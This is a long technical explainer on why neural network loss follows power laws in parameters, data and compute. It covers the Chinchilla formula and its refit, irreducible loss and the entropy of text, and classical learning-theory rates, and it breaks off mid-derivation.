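# Why Neural Scaling Laws Follow Power Laws: The Theoretical Explanations

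## What is a neural scaling law, and what must a theory of it explain?

A neural scaling law is an equation that relates a neural network's error to its size and the amount of data and computation used to train it. As these resources grow over many orders of magnitude, the error falls along smooth curves close to power laws. AI developers use the curves to forecast how well a large model will perform before they pay to train it, and to decide how large to make it. Why the curves have this shape is still an open question. The proposed explanations draw on the geometry of data, the mathematics of simple linear models, the statistics of language and the inner workings of networks.

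### Loss, parameters, data and compute

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called parameters, and N is the number of parameters. Most of the networks in this literature are language models. Given a stretch of text, a language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). Training starts from random parameter values and changes them in small steps, each making the tokens that occur in the training text slightly more probable.

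The loss is the score that training is meant to lower. For a single token, it is −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. The loss is 0.69 when p is one half, 4.6 when p is one in a hundred, and zero when p is 1. The average over many tokens is the cross-entropy loss, measured in nats. A model that gave equal probability to every token in a vocabulary of 50,000 would have a loss of 10.8 nats.

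Training loss is the average loss over the text the model learned from, and test loss is the average over text it has never seen. A large enough network can memorise its training text, so only test loss shows whether it has learned anything general. Scaling laws are nearly always about test loss. The amount of training data, D, is the number of tokens (or images, in vision). Training compute, C, is the number of arithmetic operations in the whole training run.

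### What a power law is

A power law is a relation y = A x^(−α). Multiplying x by a fixed factor divides y by a fixed factor, wherever on the curve one starts. Taking logarithms of both sides gives log y = log A − α log x, which is a straight line of slope −α on a plot where both axes are logarithmic. In an exponential decline, *adding* a fixed amount to x divides y by a fixed factor, and the curve bends ever more steeply downward on the same plot.

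The exponent α determines how much x must grow to halve y, which is by a factor of 2^(1/α). Halving y therefore takes four times as much data when α = 0.5, and 2^10, or 1,024, times as much when α = 0.1. At α = 0.1, the next halving requires another factor of 1,024.

In a scaling law, y is the reducible loss, which is the total loss minus the irreducible loss, E. E remains however large the model and its dataset become, because text is not fully predictable. After "she opened the", for example, a dozen continuations are reasonable, and no model can reliably predict which one the writer chose. Plotting the raw loss without subtracting E gives a curve that flattens out, and a straight line fitted to it is too shallow.

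### A formula for parameters and data together

Developers usually enlarge the model and the dataset together, so they need a formula in both. The usual one comes from Hoffmann and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*:

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

The second term is the loss due to having only N parameters, and the third is the loss due to having only D tokens. α is the parameter exponent α_N, and β is the data exponent α_D. People call the formula the Chinchilla law, after a 70-billion-parameter language model that the same team trained at DeepMind.

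Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, reconstructed 240 of the original data points from a published figure and found that the first fit was off, because the fitting program had stopped too early. Their own fit has E = 1.8172, A = 482.01, α = 0.3478, B = 2085.43 and β = 0.3658. Chinchilla had 70 billion parameters and about 20 training tokens for each, 1.4 trillion in all. For that model the parameter term is 482.01 divided by (7 × 10^10)^0.3478, which is about 5,915, and comes to 0.0815. The data term is 2085.43 divided by (1.4 × 10^12)^0.3658, about 27,740, and comes to 0.0752. So

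L = 1.8172 + 0.0815 + 0.0752 ≈ 1.974 nats.

A loss of 1.974 means the model typically assigns the correct token a probability of about one in seven. According to this fit, a perfect model would assign it about one in six. The irreducible term makes up 92 percent of the loss, and the power-law terms make up the remaining 0.157 nats. Unlimited data would lower the loss of a model this size only to 1.899, because the parameter term would not change.

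The formula summarizes measurements, and nobody has deduced it from first principles. *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (Barkeshli, Alfarano and Gromov, 2026) objects that the formula lacks theoretical support and often fits worse than other methods. *Ambiguous Fits* (Mlodozeniec and Frei, 2026) shows that parameter values that fit the same data almost equally well can give very different forecasts at larger scale.

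### From two exponents to the compute exponent

*Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) gives a simple estimate of training compute. When a network with N parameters processes a token, each parameter is used in roughly one multiplication and one addition, so the forward pass takes about 2N operations. The backward pass, which computes how to change each parameter, takes about twice as many. The total is about 6N operations per token, so a training run that uses each of D tokens once takes C ≈ 6ND operations. For Chinchilla this gives 5.9 × 10^23 operations.

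With a fixed budget, a larger model means fewer tokens. The compute-optimal split is the one with the lowest loss. To find it, put D = C/(6N) into the formula and increase N by a small percentage. The parameter term falls in proportion to αA/N^α, while the data term rises in proportion to βB/D^β. At the minimum the two changes cancel:

αA/N^α = βB/D^β

For Chinchilla the two sides are 0.0283 and 0.0275, so by the refitted formula the model sat almost exactly at the optimum. The condition requires N^α to grow in proportion to D^β. Since the product ND must also grow in proportion to C, the optimal model size grows as C^(β/(α+β)) and the optimal dataset as C^(α/(α+β)), the form in which Czech, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2*, state the result. Putting either expression back into its own term of the loss gives the same power of C:

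L − E ∝ C^(−α_C), with α_C = αβ/(α+β)

An equivalent form is 1/α_C = 1/α + 1/β. The compute exponent is smaller than both α and β because added compute must be split between parameters and data. The refitted values give α_C = 0.178, so ten times the compute removes about a third of the reducible loss, and halving that loss takes about 49 times the compute.

A poor split between parameters and data wastes compute. DeepMind's earlier model Gopher had 280 billion parameters, and Chinchilla used the same compute with a quarter of the parameters and four times the data. The formula gives a loss of 1.974 for Chinchilla and 1.992 for a model of Gopher's size trained on a quarter of Chinchilla's tokens. A compute-optimal model could reach 1.992 with little more than half the compute.

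### The early measurements

The measurements that posed the problem date from 2017 to 2022, and most of the networks in them are tiny by present standards. Learning theory had long predicted power laws in the amount of data, usually with an exponent of 0.5 or 1. Hestness, Narang and colleagues (2017) tested this at Baidu in *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically*, using about 50 years of processor time. They trained networks on larger and larger portions of datasets in four fields. They found power laws, but most of the exponents were much smaller than predicted: about 0.07 for predicting words, 0.13 for translation, 0.30 for speech recognition and 0.31 to 0.35 for the main measures in image classification. They also noted that a network trained on very little data does no better than guessing, and that with enough data the curve must eventually flatten because of the irreducible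 error.

Rosenfeld and colleagues (2019), in *A Constructive Prediction of the Generalization Error Across Scales*, noted that such results related error to data alone, and looked for a function that predicts error from both data and model size. Kaplan and colleagues then made scaling laws famous by training transformers, the type of network behind modern language models, with from 768 to 1.5 billion parameters. They reported exponents of 0.076 for parameters, 0.095 for data and 0.050 for compute. Doubling the parameters multiplied the loss by 0.95. Their formulas had no term for irreducible loss. According to Barkeshli and colleagues, this omission can make an exponent less than half its correct value, so these figures are not directly comparable with the Chinchilla ones.

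Kaplan and colleagues concluded that additional compute should go mainly into larger models, with five times the parameters but only twice the data for every tenfold increase in compute. In 2022, Hoffmann and colleagues concluded from more than 400 training runs that parameters and data should instead grow at the same rate. Chinchilla, the model they trained on this principle, beat the much larger Gopher on a wide range of tasks. Much of the disagreement came from differences in counting, chiefly whether the parameter count includes the table that turns tokens into numbers. Hoffmann and colleagues' rule of about 20 training tokens per parameter has held up rather well. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues, 2025) reports that three conflicting ways of counting the original models' parameters, up to 15 percent apart, all give a ratio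 of about 20.

### What needs explaining

In *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) group scaling laws with Kepler's and Hooke's laws as simple regularities that experiments can establish before anyone knows the mechanism. A theory of scaling laws must explain three facts.

A theory must explain, among other things, why loss falls as a power law, since nothing obvious rules out an exponential decline or a fast decline that suddenly stops. Under a power law, doubling a model's size reduces the loss by the same percentage at a million parameters as at a billion, and there is no particular scale at which learning is finished.

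A theory must also explain the value of the exponent. If it predicts 0.5 and experiments give 0.07, it has left out whatever makes real data hard to learn. Explaining the value matters in practice because, as Barkeshli and colleagues remark, knowing what sets the exponents might show how far anyone can raise them.

The third fact is that the exponent depends little on the network. Hestness and colleagues compared two different designs of word-predicting network, and both had an exponent of 0.066, to within about one percent. Changing the training algorithm of a character-predicting network lowered its loss by about 5 percent but changed the exponent only from 0.094 to 0.095. Better designs lowered the loss with little effect on the exponent. Kaplan and colleagues varied the ratio of width to depth in their transformers by a factor of 40 while keeping the number of parameters fixed, and the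 loss changed by only a few percent.

This similarity has limits. In the same experiments, an older type of network, the LSTM, matched transformers on tokens early in a passage but fell behind on later ones. Lavie, Levi and Kahn (2026), in *Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization*, warn that exponents can change with how the data are prepared and whether the network learns new internal features during training. Still, when such different networks have nearly the same exponent, it is natural to suspect that the exponent comes from the data. Lavie and colleagues call this a leading hypothesis.

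### An argument that many theories share

Suppose that what there is to learn about a dataset comes as a list of separate items. An item might be a fact, a rule of grammar or a direction in which images vary; the argument works the same way for all of them. Learning an item removes a fixed amount of loss. Rank the items by that amount, largest first, and let the k-th contribute k^(−(1+α)), taking the contribution of the first item as the unit. A network that has learned the first n items is left with the loss from all the others:

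R(n) = Σ_(k>n) k^(−(1+α)) ≈ ∫_n^∞ k^(−(1+α)) dk = n^(−α)/α

The remainder is a power law in n, with exponent α. A rough estimate shows why the exponent is α instead of 1 + α. The n items between rank n and rank 2n are each worth roughly n^(−(1+α)), so together they are worth roughly n × n^(−(1+α)) = n^(−α).

If α = 0.5, the first three items contribute 1, 0.35 and 0.19 to the loss, and the whole infinite list adds up to 2.61. The remaining loss is about 0.2 after 100 items and about 0.02 after 10,000. Multiplying the number of items by 100 therefore cuts the remaining loss to a tenth, which matches an exponent of 0.5.

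The power law depends on how the contributions shrink and on the order in which the network learns the items. If each contribution were half the previous one, the remainder would halve with every item learned, and the loss would fall exponentially. If the list stopped at a million items, a network that learned 10,000 of them at random would on average still have 99 percent of the loss left, whereas one that learned the largest 10,000 would have less than 1 percent left. So a theory of this type must explain what the items are, why their contributions follow a power law, and why networks learn the largest ones first.

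The theory also has to specify how the number of items learned, n, grows with each resource. If n grows in proportion to the number of parameters, then α_N = α. If n grows only as the square root of the amount of data, then α_D = α/2, so the same list produces two different exponents. If the list is a property of the data, the exponent's insensitivity to architecture follows naturally. When one design learns half as many items as another at every size, its reducible loss is larger by the constant factor 2^α, which appears on logarithmic axes as a parallel line slightly higher.

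## Are the loss curves really power laws, and what loss can never be removed?

The power law is supposed to hold for the reducible loss, which nobody measures directly. Experimenters measure the total loss and then estimate the irreducible loss E, usually from the same curve they use to estimate the exponent α, so an error in E causes an error in α.

Suppose the true curve is L = E + A x^(−α). If someone plots the raw loss on two logarithmic axes, the slope at any point is

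−α × (L − E)/L

The apparent exponent is therefore the true exponent times the reducible share of the loss. If half the loss is reducible, α appears to be half its true value. For Chinchilla the share is 8 percent, so the compute exponent of 0.178 would appear to be 0.014. Overestimating E instead makes the exponent too large, because subtracting too much makes the remaining loss fall towards zero too quickly.

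Barkeshli and colleagues measured the effect on six Pythia models of different sizes, all trained on 300 billion tokens of one dataset. Including the offset E nearly doubled the parameter exponent and cut the mean squared error of the fit almost tenfold. They expect the same correction to apply to the exponent of 0.07 that *Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling* (Henighan, Kaplan and colleagues, 2020) reported for language without an offset. A theory that correctly derives 0.07 from the properties of text may therefore have explained a fitting error. The difference is large, since halving the part of the loss that follows the power law takes about 20,000 times the parameters at an exponent of 0.07 and about 140 times at 0.14.

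### How good is the evidence for a power law?

A straight line on logarithmic axes is weak evidence of a power law. In *Power-law distributions in empirical data*, Clauset, Shalizi and Newman (2007) drew 10,000 numbers from a power-law distribution with an exponent of 2.5, then fitted straight lines to logarithmic histograms of them, as many scientists did. The lines gave exponents between 1.2 and 1.5. Their own procedure first estimates the exponent together with the point beyond which the power law should hold. It then tests whether the deviations from the fitted law are larger than chance would produce, and rejects the law if the p-value is 0.1 or less. Finally, it compares the law with rival formulas by a likelihood ratio, which measures how much more probable one formula makes the data than another. The procedure ruled out a power law for some of the 24 datasets they tested, all of which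 people had conjectured to follow one.

They wrote this for probability distributions, such as the sizes of cities. A loss curve, by contrast, is a few dozen measurements at sizes that the experimenter chose. The formulas do not apply directly to loss curves, but the requirements do, and scaling research only partly meets them.

Barkeshli and colleagues fitted each of their loss curves with a power law plus a constant and with an exponential plus a constant, a + be^(−cx), which has the same number of adjustable values. For a two-layer transformer trained on web text, the power law's squared error was about 50 times smaller for loss against data and about 11 times smaller for loss against parameters. Across their experiments, the power law's advantage was clearest for data. These results rule out the exponential, but it was a weak alternative because it falls almost entirely within a factor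 of ten or so in x, while the measured curves fall over several factors of ten. A slowly bending curve would be much harder to tell from a power law.

They did not run the second step, a test of whether the remaining deviations are larger than chance. It would be hard to run because each point on a scaling curve is the best result of a search over training settings, in their case 14 learning rates with three random starts each. A better search might help some sizes more than others and so change the exponent. They note that perfect tuning at every size might, in principle, remove the power law in N altogether, because training often fails to find better solutions that a small network could represent. The fitted values also changed with the range of sizes included.

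The two-variable Chinchilla formula fits less well than separate power laws in D for each model size. Barkeshli and colleagues fitted such curves, each with its own offset and exponent, to the 240 data points reconstructed by Besiroglu and colleagues. The mean squared error was 7.76 × 10^(−5), compared with 4.77 × 10^(−4) for the formula. Some of that sixfold improvement is automatic because the separate curves have many more adjustable parameters. But a small neural network and a kernel method, both general-purpose regression methods, also predicted held-out points with roughly half the formula's error, which extra flexibility alone does not explain. The separate data exponents ranged from about 0.3 to 0.6, with a mean of 0.41, while the formula uses 0.37 for all model sizes.

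If the data exponent changes with model size, then the loss is not a sum of one term for parameters and one for data. *Skaling* (2026) also suggests that the loss is not such a sum. It uses a form that couples the two terms instead, which reduced the error of extrapolation to larger models from 1.48 to 0.47 on one large set of training runs. At the farthest points, though, the two forms had similar errors (2.46 against 2.32).

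Some of the spread in exponents may not be real, because E, A and α can compensate for one another. A slightly lower E, with a correspondingly lower α and an adjusted A, gives almost the same curve over the measured range. Mlodozeniec and Frei mapped the parameter values that fit a synthetic dataset well and found a long, curved region instead of a point. In another synthetic example, they extrapolated two fits whose errors were within 1 percent of the lowest possible error. At 300 times the training range, the fits differed by a factor of 75 in the compute they predicted for reaching a given loss. On four published sets of training runs, fits at least as good as the one the standard procedure returned differed by factors of 14 to 146. Part of that range comes from the standard procedure stopping short of the best fit, and the rest is real ambiguity in the data.

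A power law with an offset describes the curves well over the measured range and fits much better than an exponential. The exponents are much less certain than the quality of the fits suggests, so missing a published exponent by 20 percent is little evidence against a theory.

### Entropy and divergence

For cross-entropy loss, theory says what E should be. Let p be the true probabilities of the possible next tokens in some context, and q the model's. The expected loss splits exactly into two parts:

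−Σ p ln q = −Σ p ln p + Σ p ln(p/q)

The first sum on the right is the entropy of p, which measures how unpredictable the text is and does not depend on the model. The second is the Kullback–Leibler divergence of q from p, which is zero when the model's probabilities are exactly right and positive otherwise. If a sentence has two possible continuations with probabilities 0.7 and 0.3, and a model gives each 0.5, its expected loss is 0.693 nats. More training could remove at most 0.082 nats of that, the divergence, because the other 0.611 is entropy.

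*Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) uses this identity, averaged over contexts, to equate the floor of the loss with the loss of the best possible predictor. Henighan and colleagues had earlier interpreted their fitted curves in the same way, with the constant as an estimate of the data's entropy and the power-law term as an estimate of the divergence. They state that this interpretation assumes a transformer would match the true distribution exactly with unlimited data, and then unlimited size and compute. If it would not, the constant also includes some divergence.

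They had some evidence for this from images. They trained transformers to predict the colour values of small pictures one at a time, and estimated the constant twice, once from the curve of loss against model size and once from the curve of loss against compute. The two estimates were 3.12 and 3.13 nats per token for pictures of 8 by 8 pixels, and 2.20 and 2.21 for pictures of 32 by 32. By the fitted curve, the loss of a model with a billion parameters was within about 0.02 nats per token of the constant on the smallest pictures, or about 4 nats for a whole picture. For mathematics problems the two estimates disagreed, at 0.28 and 0.14. They fitted no constant for language, because even the largest models of 2020 were not enough for a meaningful estimate.

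The constant term in a fitted loss curve is not necessarily an entropy. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024) gives an example from sparse autoencoders, networks that learn to reconstruct another network's internal activity from a small number of active features. A large enough autoencoder can reconstruct its input perfectly, so the researchers expected no constant, yet the fit was substantially worse without one. They suspect that some of the activity is close to noise, and that the error on this part falls with a far smaller exponent. On random noise they measured an exponent of 0.04, which means that making the autoencoder ten times larger lowers the error by only 9 percent. Over a limited range of sizes, such a term is almost indistinguishable from a constant. The fits for language models do not rule out the same effect, so part of the loss considered irreducible could be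 falling very slowly.

### The entropy depends on the context

The floor also depends on how much of the earlier text the model sees. Let H_n be the conditional entropy of the next token given the n tokens before it:

H_n = average of −ln P(x_(n+1) | x_1, …, x_n)

where P is the true probability. Extra context cannot make an ideal predictor worse, so H_n falls or stays level as n grows. Its limit H_∞ is the entropy rate, the unpredictability that remains when the whole past is known.

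*Prediction and Entropy of Printed English* (Shannon, 1951) estimated this entropy for English in bits per letter (one bit is 0.693 nats). If all 26 letters were equally likely, each would carry 4.70 bits. Accounting for letter frequencies lowers this to 4.14, knowing the previous letter lowers it to 3.56, and knowing the previous two lowers it to about 3.3. Tables for longer sequences did not exist, so Shannon had a person guess each letter of an unfamiliar passage until they got it right. The list of guess counts contains the same information as the passage, because an identical twin who made the same guesses could rebuild the text from it. Most letters took one guess, and Shannon used the frequency of each guess count to derive upper and lower bounds on the entropy. With about 100 letters of context, the person's first guess was right 80 times in 100, and the entropy was roughly one bit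 per letter. Shannon warned that over longer stretches the figures become erratic and depend on the type of text.

Shannon thought the curve was levelling off at around 100 letters. *Excess entropy in natural language* (Dębowski, 2011) recounts that in 1990 the German engineer Wolfgang Hilberg replotted the data on logarithmic axes, saw about a dozen points near a straight line, and conjectured that the total entropy of a block of n letters grows as √n. Each further letter would then add entropy proportional to 1/√n, which shrinks to zero as n grows, so in the limit the past would determine the next letter completely. Dębowski thinks this is unrealistic, though he adds that "we may be wrong".

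The version in use today keeps the power law and drops the zero:

H_n − H_∞ ∝ n^(−γ)

Adding up the contributions of n tokens gives a block entropy of S(n) ≈ H_∞ n + c n^(1−γ), for γ below 1. Two neighbouring blocks of n tokens share 2S(n) − S(2n) of information. The H_∞ terms cancel, leaving a quantity that grows as n^(1−γ). So the hypothesis does not depend on a particular value of H_∞, and in principle one can test it without knowing that value.

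Language models have extended the guessing game far beyond 100 letters. In *Large language models and the entropy of English*, Scheibner, Smith and Bialek (2025) ran four models with 1 to 8 billion parameters on English text and recorded the loss per character as the context grew. On web pages, the loss was still falling at about 10,000 characters, with no sign of a plateau, though much more slowly than the short-range data suggested. On poetry, it seemed to level off. In *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language*, Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026) use the decay of H_n to predict the data exponent. For contexts of at most a few tens of tokens, they fitted γ = 0.325 for a collection of simple children's stories and 0.265 for Wikipedia articles. Both teams measured a model's loss, which cannot be lower than H_n. The web-page curve is equally compatible with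 an entropy rate of zero and with a plateau somewhat below the last measured point.

E, the loss that no amount of parameters or data can remove, therefore changes with the context length T. A model usually trains on every position in its window, so the lowest loss it can reach is the average of H_1 to H_T. Under Hilberg's hypothesis, that average exceeds H_∞ by an amount proportional to T^(−γ). With γ near 0.3, doubling the window removes about a fifth of the excess.

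### Why published values disagree

Even for one set of experiments, the estimate of the irreducible loss E depends on the fit. For the Chinchilla experiments, Hoffmann and colleagues originally estimated 1.6934 nats per token, while Besiroglu and colleagues' refit gave 1.8172, with a standard error of 0.03. The data exponent also rose, from 0.285 to 0.366, as expected when less of the loss counts as reducible. The refit changed E by only a small fraction of Chinchilla's total loss of about 2, but it lowered the model's estimated reducible loss by nearly a third, from 0.227 nats to 0.157.

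Estimates of the irreducible loss also differ because researchers measure different things. Barkeshli and colleagues estimated the entropy of an educational web corpus at roughly 3.18 nats per token, far above either Chinchilla value. Their models read only 50 tokens at a time and most had two layers, so this figure is the lowest loss that shallow models with short contexts can approach. A fit to two-layer models that read 100 tokens at a time from the same corpus gave 2.80.

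The tokenizer, which cuts text into tokens, also matters because longer tokens carry more information. Converting to bits per character removes most of this effect. If tokens average four to five characters, as Scheibner and colleagues report for their models, the refitted Chinchilla value is 0.52 to 0.66 bits per character. *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models* (2026) extrapolates from recent public models to 0.593 bits per byte with 512 bytes of context (in English, a byte is nearly always one character). The best model in that comparison, Kimi-K2-Base, had reached 0.638. These figures are surprisingly close given the different corpora and contexts, and all are well below Shannon's one bit.

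### Is there a true distribution of text?

All of this assumes that the next token has a true probability, but it is unclear where that probability would come from. Barkeshli and colleagues say that the entropy of natural language has no intrinsic definition, because no true generative model exists to define it. Dębowski similarly objects to speaking of the entropy of a single text, because entropy is a property of a distribution. For individual texts, he suggests using algorithmic complexity, the length of the shortest program that prints the text. This measure needs no probabilities, but no general procedure can compute it.

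E is a property of the population from which both the training text and the test text are sampled, such as all the pages a particular crawler and filter might have collected, so a different filter gives a different E. Researchers usually let the corpus define the distribution, but the corpus can't itself be the population, because almost every 50-token passage in a finite corpus occurs only once. The passage then determines the next token, and H_50 is close to zero. A model that reached this floor would have memorised the corpus.

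The definition also limits what one can learn by testing a trained model on other text. Cagnetta and colleagues point out that when a model is trained on one corpus and tested on another, its loss need not converge to the second corpus's entropy, however large the model grows. The loss then includes a divergence between the two corpora that scale does not remove. For the same reason, Scheibner and colleagues cannot say whether poetry is inherently less predictable than web pages or only rarer in the training data.

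For theories of the exponent, the floor E only needs to stay fixed as N or D grows, which it does if the corpus, tokenizer and context length stay the same. Comparing exponents across experiments that differ in these respects is riskier, because each exponent depends on that experiment's estimate of E.

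## What do classical learning theory and information theory predict?

Statisticians and physicists worked out how error should fall with the amount of data long before large language models existed. The classical exponents of 1 and 0.5 are higher than those measured on real data, and they mostly apply to models with a fixed number of parameters. The theory predicts that error falls more slowly when what is being learned can't be described by a fixed number of parameters.

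### A fixed number of parameters

Suppose a learner knows everything about a data source except the values of p parameters. Estimating each parameter from D noisy examples leaves an error of about 1/√D, as does estimating a coin's bias from D tosses. The expected loss is lowest at the true parameter values, and near a smooth minimum it rises with the square of the distance from that minimum. The excess loss is therefore proportional to 1/D, so the exponent is 1 whatever the parameters represent. For cross-entropy, the excess loss is p/(2D) nats.

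Error rates, which count wrong answers, behave less uniformly. *Four Types of Learning Curves* (Amari, Fujita and Shinomoto, 1992) uses an approximation from physics to classify machines that learn to make decisions by how their error falls with D. If the training answers contain no noise, the error falls as 1/D when only one parameter setting is correct, and as 1/D² when a whole region of settings is correct. If the answers are noisy, the error of a deterministic machine falls as 1/√D, while the error of a machine with random outputs falls toward a constant, with the gap shrinking as 1/D.

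A counting argument shows where 1/D and 1/√D come from. Suppose there are F candidate rules, one of them correct, and D examples without noise. A rule that is wrong on a fraction ε of inputs agrees with all D examples with probability (1 − ε)^D, or about e^(−εD). On average, at most F e^(−εD) rules with an error above ε fit all the examples. This number is below a small δ when ε exceeds ln(F/δ)/D, so with probability at least 1 − δ, every rule that fits all the examples has an error below ln(F/δ)/D.

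With noise, even the best rule has some error rate ε_min, and the learner picks the rule with the fewest mistakes on the examples. Haussler, Kearns and colleagues (1996), in *Rigorous Learning Curve Bounds from Statistical Mechanics*, give the bound

ε ≤ ε_min + 2√(ε_min L/D) + L/D, with L = ln(F/δ)

The square root appears because the learner has to estimate each rule's error rate from D examples, and rates closer together than about 1/√D are hard to tell apart. The L/D term is larger until D reaches L/(4ε_min). A network with 1,000 weights, each either +1 or −1, has 2^1000 possible settings, so L is about 698 for δ = 0.01. If ε_min is 5 percent, the bound changes from falling as 1/D to falling as 1/√D at about 3,500 examples.

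For infinite lists of rules, the standard theory replaces L with the Vapnik–Chervonenkis dimension, the largest number of inputs that the rules can label in every possible way. These bounds hold for any distribution of inputs, but they give no useful limit on the error when D is smaller than the dimension. For networks, the dimension is presumably close to the number of weights. Haussler and colleagues cite experiments on handwritten characters in which networks sometimes generalized well from considerably fewer examples than that.

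In all these bounds, once D is large, the excess error falls at least as fast as 1/√D, an exponent of 0.5. Exponents that stay as low as 0.07 (word prediction) or 0.37 (the refitted Chinchilla law) while D grows by many factors of ten therefore don't fit a problem of fixed, modest complexity.

### Sudden drops

Some learning curves in this theory are not power laws. *Learning from examples in large neural networks* (Sompolinsky, Tishby and Seung, 1990) analyzes learning with statistical mechanics, the physics of systems with very many parts. It finds that the test error eventually falls as 1/D when the training error varies smoothly with continuous weights, but can jump to zero when the weights can take only discrete values. *Statistical mechanics of learning from examples* (Seung, Sompolinsky and Tishby, 1992) extends the analysis and concludes that the number of examples needed for a given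 improvement is generally proportional to the number of weights.

The jump comes from a competition between how many wrong rules there are and how quickly the data eliminate them. Let r = D/N be the number of examples per weight, and suppose that about e^(N s(ε)) rules have error ε. After D noiseless examples the expected number of survivors is about

exp(N [s(ε) + r ln(1 − ε)])

For large N, this number is enormous if the bracket is positive and negligible if it is negative. The learner's error cannot exceed the largest ε at which the bracket is positive.

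Haussler and colleagues worked this out for a perceptron, a network that outputs the sign of a weighted sum of its inputs, with every weight equal to +1 or −1. As r, the number of examples per weight, rises to 1.448, the bound falls slowly to about 26 percent error. Just beyond that point, it drops to zero because no wrong rule still fits the data. (Less rigorous calculations put the true jump at 1.245.) The drop is sudden because few wrong rules are almost right. With 1,000 weights, changing a single one already changes the answer on 2 percent of inputs. The data eliminate the few rules that are almost right before the far more numerous rules at 26 percent error. The simple bound L/D ignores this difference in numbers, so it would require about 35,000 examples instead of 1,448. Continuous weights allow rules at every distance from the correct one, so the error shrinks gradually.

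When Haussler and colleagues excluded the correct rule from the candidates, the jump in their bound disappeared once the best candidate's error exceeded about 1.2 percent. However, Seung and colleagues warn that their simpler approximations often give the wrong curve when no candidate is exactly right, as is surely normal for a language model.

### When the unknown is a whole function

Nonparametric statistics drops the assumption of a fixed list of parameters. The learner knows only that the unknown function is smooth, and describes it in more detail as data accumulate. Stone (1982), in *Optimal Global Rates of Convergence for Nonparametric Regression*, found the best possible rate for a function of d variables with s derivatives. In terms of squared error it is

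squared error ∝ D^(−2s/(2s+d))

We can roughly derive Stone's rate by dividing the input space into cells of width h and fitting a simple polynomial in each. Within a cell, a function with s derivatives differs from its polynomial by about h^s, which contributes h^(2s) to the squared error. Each cell holds about D h^d examples, so noise contributes about 1/(D h^d). Smaller cells reduce the first contribution and increase the second. The two balance when h = D^(−1/(2s+d)), and substituting this into h^(2s) gives Stone's rate.

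For s = 2 and d = 2, the exponent is about 0.67 (4/6), and halving the squared error takes about 2.8 times as much data (2^1.5). For s = 2 and d = 100, the exponent is about 0.038 (4/104), and halving the error takes about 67 million times as much (2^26). This is called the curse of dimensionality, and it arises because most cells in a space of 100 dimensions are empty and smoothness alone gives the learner little information about them.

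A colour picture of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 numbers. With s = 2, Stone's exponent would be 0.0013, and no conceivable dataset would be large enough to produce a visible improvement. Hestness and colleagues measured exponents above 0.3 for image classification. The two results are consistent because Stone's rate applies to the hardest functions with s derivatives, and the functions that networks learn in practice are evidently much easier.

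They could be easier in several ways. Natural data may vary in far fewer directions than they have coordinates, in which case a smaller intrinsic dimension replaces d. The function may be much smoother, which helps because the exponent depends only on the ratio of s to d. With 50 derivatives in 100 dimensions, the exponent would be 0.5. Or the function may have a structure that suits networks. In *Information-Theoretic Foundations for Neural Scaling Laws*, Jeon and Van Roy (2024) prove that if a certain kind of neural network with d inputs generated the data, an ideal learner's error due to limited data is at most proportional to d/D, ignoring logarithmic factors. Under this bound, going from 2 inputs to 100 multiplies the data requirement by about 50 but leaves the exponent at 1.

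### Loss as information still to be learned

Both kinds of curve follow from a single identity in information theory. A Bayesian learner starts with a prior probability for every possible source, updates these probabilities after each example, and predicts by averaging the sources' predictions, weighted by their current probabilities. If the source is drawn from that prior, no other predictor has a lower average loss.

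Let S be the unknown source and X_1, X_2, … the examples it generates independently. After n examples, the Bayesian learner's expected loss on the next one is the entropy H(X_(n+1) | X_1, …, X_n). Someone who knew the source would have the loss H(X_(n+1) | S). The difference is the information that the next example carries about S beyond what the first n revealed. Adding up these differences gives

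total excess loss over D examples = I(S; X_1, …, X_D)

where I is mutual information, the reduction in uncertainty about S that the data bring. The excess loss at any moment is the rate at which this total is growing.

With p unknown parameters, D examples narrow the uncertainty in each from a fixed width to about 1/√D. This provides ½ ln D nats of information per parameter, or about (p/2) ln D in total, which grows at a rate of p/(2D), the same result as before. For p = 1,000, a second million examples would add only 347 nats in total. *A universal theorem on learning curves* proves a similar result for noiseless yes-or-no machines of any architecture, with p/D in place of p/(2D). The factor of two makes sense because noiseless answers can locate a boundary to within about 1/D instead of 1/√D, which doubles the nats per parameter.

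Bialek, Nemenman and Tishby (2001), in *Predictability, complexity and learning*, extended this to any sequence by measuring how much information its past contains about its future. They illustrated the possible outcomes with three simulated chains of a billion magnetic spins, each pointing up or down. In the first, neighbouring spins influenced each other with a fixed strength, and the information soon stopped growing because there was nothing further to learn. In the second, the strength changed at random every 400,000 spins, so an observer had one number to estimate, and the information grew logarithmically. In the third, spins had random influences on each other at all distances. Longer observation kept revealing weaker, longer-range influences, and the information grew as a power of the length observed.

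The power law can be explained by supposing that the number of parameters the data can resolve grows as D^ν. Substituting this number for p in p/(2D) gives an excess loss proportional to D^(ν−1), so the exponent is 1 − ν. Stone's rate is a special case in which the number of cells, h^(−d), grows as D^(d/(2s+d)), so ν is d/(2s+d) and the exponent is 2s/(2s+d). Bialek and colleagues calculated one example in full, a smooth probability distribution over a single variable, for which the data resolve about √D bins and the exponent is 0.5.

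For the refitted Chinchilla exponent of 0.37, ν would be 0.63, so ten times the data would let an ideal learner resolve about 4.3 times as many parameters. For an exponent of 0.07, ν would be 0.93, and the number of resolvable parameters would grow almost in proportion to the data. These figures assume that the network extracts everything the data contain, but loss could also fall slowly because an inefficient learner is modeling a simple source. The argument also assumes that the number of resolvable parameters grows as a power law, so it derives one power law from another. Bialek and colleagues saw only hints that language belongs in the power-law class.

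### A compute-optimal law for an ideal learner

The argument so far puts no limit on model size. Jeon and Van Roy add one and derive the best division of compute between parameters and data. Their source is a network that has d inputs and an infinitely wide hidden layer and outputs the probability of a yes-or-no label. The width has to be infinite because a large enough model would have nothing more to learn from a finite source. A number K controls the source's complexity, and only about K hidden units have large weights.

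The learner's network has n hidden units. Its error is at most the sum of two terms:

(information in the smaller network about the source)/D + (error of the smaller network after unlimited data)

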